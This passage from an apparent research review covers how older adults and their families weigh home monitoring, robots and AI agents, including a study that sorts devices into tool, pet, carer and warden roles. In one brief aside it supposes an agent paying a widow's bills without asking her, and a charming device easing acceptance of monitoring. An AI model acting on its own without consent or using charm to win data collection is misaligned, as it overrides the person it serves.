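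Others assumed that their parents would agree. One thought that a parent who refused might only be afraid of being a burden. This is sometimes true, but a parent can't effectively refuse if the child treats every refusal that way. One participant saw no need for privacy between relatives, while another imagined a parent objecting to sharing a heart rate: "You are my child, not my doctor." Tian and colleagues did not interview the parents, so the study can't show which children had judged them correctly.

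Parents can misjudge their children too. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) sent a son daily AI-written summaries of his mother's activities for three months. She had said she was willing to share anything, but once the summaries began, she worried that he would think she never went out, because they described her as mostly sedentary and focused on her movements around the kitchen. She wanted them to mention that she walked her dog. She also thought her heart-rate readings might alarm him, but he was not worried by the occasional low reading at night.

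Each sentence about the mother's day could be accurate and the summary could still mislead, because the sensors captured some activities better than others. The study covered only one pair, who didn't talk much about such things, so it can't show how common the problem is. Letting the mother edit each summary before it went out would have helped, but she could then have left out a bad day.

Some children who get a camera end up disliking it. *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* (2025) describes a son who put a camera in the room of his mother, who had mild cognitive impairment, and felt uncomfortable watching her change clothes. The children who favoured cameras in Berridge and Wetle's study may not have thought of this.

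*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (2022) attributes these disagreements to the different risks and benefits that parents and children face. For example, a camera reassures a daughter, but her mother has to live with it. The larger American survey of older adults and caregivers found gaps in the same direction.

### One robot, several roles

People of similar age and health can also disagree about the same device. For *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026) invited 13 people aged 60 to 70 to try a simulated smart home in Manchester. Each tried two of four devices: a voice with no visible body, a smart speaker, a robotic cat and a humanoid robot called Ziggy. All four could do the same things, such as calling for help after a fall or commenting on frequent trips to the bathroom.

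The researchers sorted the reactions into four roles, according to whether people welcomed a relationship with the device and whether they felt it left them in control:

| | Person feels less in control | Person feels in control |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes a relationship | Carer: cat, Ziggy | Pet: cat, speaker |
| Doesn't want a relationship | Warden: Ziggy, bodiless voice | Tool: speaker, bodiless voice |

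Every device appears in two roles, so a designer can't make an agent a carer just by giving it a friendly face. One woman called Ziggy "a remote carer" with her best interests at heart, though she also wanted it to be less "in your face". Another woman found Ziggy threatening because she couldn't tell what it was going to do.

Some of the older adults in the study, who had no cognitive decline, already wanted something more like company. This complicates the idea that healthy people want a quiet tool. But the four roles are a way of organising comments from a small group, and only seven people tried Ziggy. The paper also uses "autonomy" inconsistently, sometimes for how independently the device acts and sometimes for how much independence it leaves its user. More of the first can mean less of the second, as when an agent pays the widow's bills without asking her.

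Participants seemed more willing to accept constant monitoring from a device they saw as a pet. Companies may find this useful, but it should worry families, because the cat collected the same information as Ziggy. The widow should decide what an agent may record before its charm can influence her.

### Culture

The best evidence on culture comes from a system that people used at home. Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, studied six American apartment buildings for low-income older people, where the housing organisation had offered residents the same motion sensors for six years at $5 to $15 a month. None of the more than 200 Russian-born residents adopted them, and Asian immigrants gave them up at the highest rate.

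People did behave differently, but the explanations are largely conjecture. Social workers thought the Russian-born residents expected hands-on help because they had grown up under socialism. But the researchers interviewed residents only in English and Korean, and none of the residents they interviewed was born in Russia. Most of the Russian-born residents also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which already paid for an alarm button. Only 23 residents across all six buildings were using the sensors at the time, so most people of every background had presumably turned them down or stopped using them.

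Many Asian residents had accepted the sensors largely to appease the social workers who offered them. Anyone who offers free or cheap sensors should consider that a resident may sign up out of politeness without wanting them. Some Chinese- and Korean-born residents didn't want early intervention if they became severely ill, saying, "When the time comes, I am ready," so a faster rescue wasn't necessarily a benefit to them. Berridge and colleagues do not draw general conclusions about cultural groups from their interviews.

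In a comparison of emergency alarms in Sweden and the United States, Swedish participants received the alarms through public home care and regarded access as a right. Americans saw them as something to buy and were more hesitant. This difference may reflect how each country pays for care more than what people think of monitoring.

Chang and colleagues cite research suggesting that ageing parents in individualistic families keep power longer than those in collectivist ones, and that handing it to their children causes more conflict. They suggest that agents might encourage the more harmonious pattern. But a family can be harmonious because the mother gives in early, and an agent that encouraged her to would be taking her children's side. People who share a culture can also disagree, as the only children with parents in China did about privacy within the family.

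### Living alone, children, money and experience

In Choi's South Korean interviews, people who lived alone were less willing to share information from home monitoring than those who lived with others. But someone who guards her privacy may still want company. One participant in the Manchester study who lived alone preferred Ziggy to the bodiless voice because it gave her "a sense of having someone else there". An agent could satisfy both wishes by providing company without reporting to anyone.

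The evidence about people without children is mostly conjecture. In Chang and colleagues' companion study, people without children seemed more willing to let an agent take control, but the researchers gave no counts. Eight of the 18 women in Berridge and Wetle's study had no support person the researchers could recruit, and the comparison of mothers and children leaves these women out.

There is also no good evidence that poorer people draw the line in a different place. Most participants in the interviews by Chang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Berridge and Wetle had low incomes or lived in low-income areas, so none of these studies can compare them with richer people. The larger American survey found no significant effect of income on acceptance. But money does affect what alternatives people have. A 76-year-old caregiver told Chang and colleagues that she couldn't afford to hire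 help, and that with an affordable, reliable system she and her husband "could go to the movies or something". In the apartment buildings, one resident needed a home aide but couldn't afford one and wasn't eligible for Medicaid, so the housing organisation could offer only sensors. If she had accepted them, that wouldn't have meant she preferred them to an aide.

By 2019, Medicaid in some states had begun to pay for all three technologies in Berridge and Wetle's study. Officials running these programmes expected families to disagree and struggled to decide when it would be ethical to side with the caregiver. A state that pays for a camera but not for enough hours of human help puts pressure on the older person to accept the camera.

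Several studies have measured the effect of experience with technology, with mixed results. In the American survey, people who owned more devices were more accepting, perhaps because people who like technology buy more of it. Choi found that people with better internet skills were less willing to share monitoring data. In Huang's survey, the link between intensive monitoring and feeling that the system was making one's decisions was weaker among people with higher digital literacy. The Manchester researchers chose people with varied experience, including four who owned no smart devices, but did not compare their answers.

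Living with monitoring may change people's minds more than owning a smart speaker does. In Boise and colleagues' study, 60% of participants had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns grew over a year, although willingness to share with family and doctors stayed high. So the widow might keep her sensors but come to like them less. If her daughter asks only whether to remove them, she may never find out that her mother would prefer them in fewer rooms.
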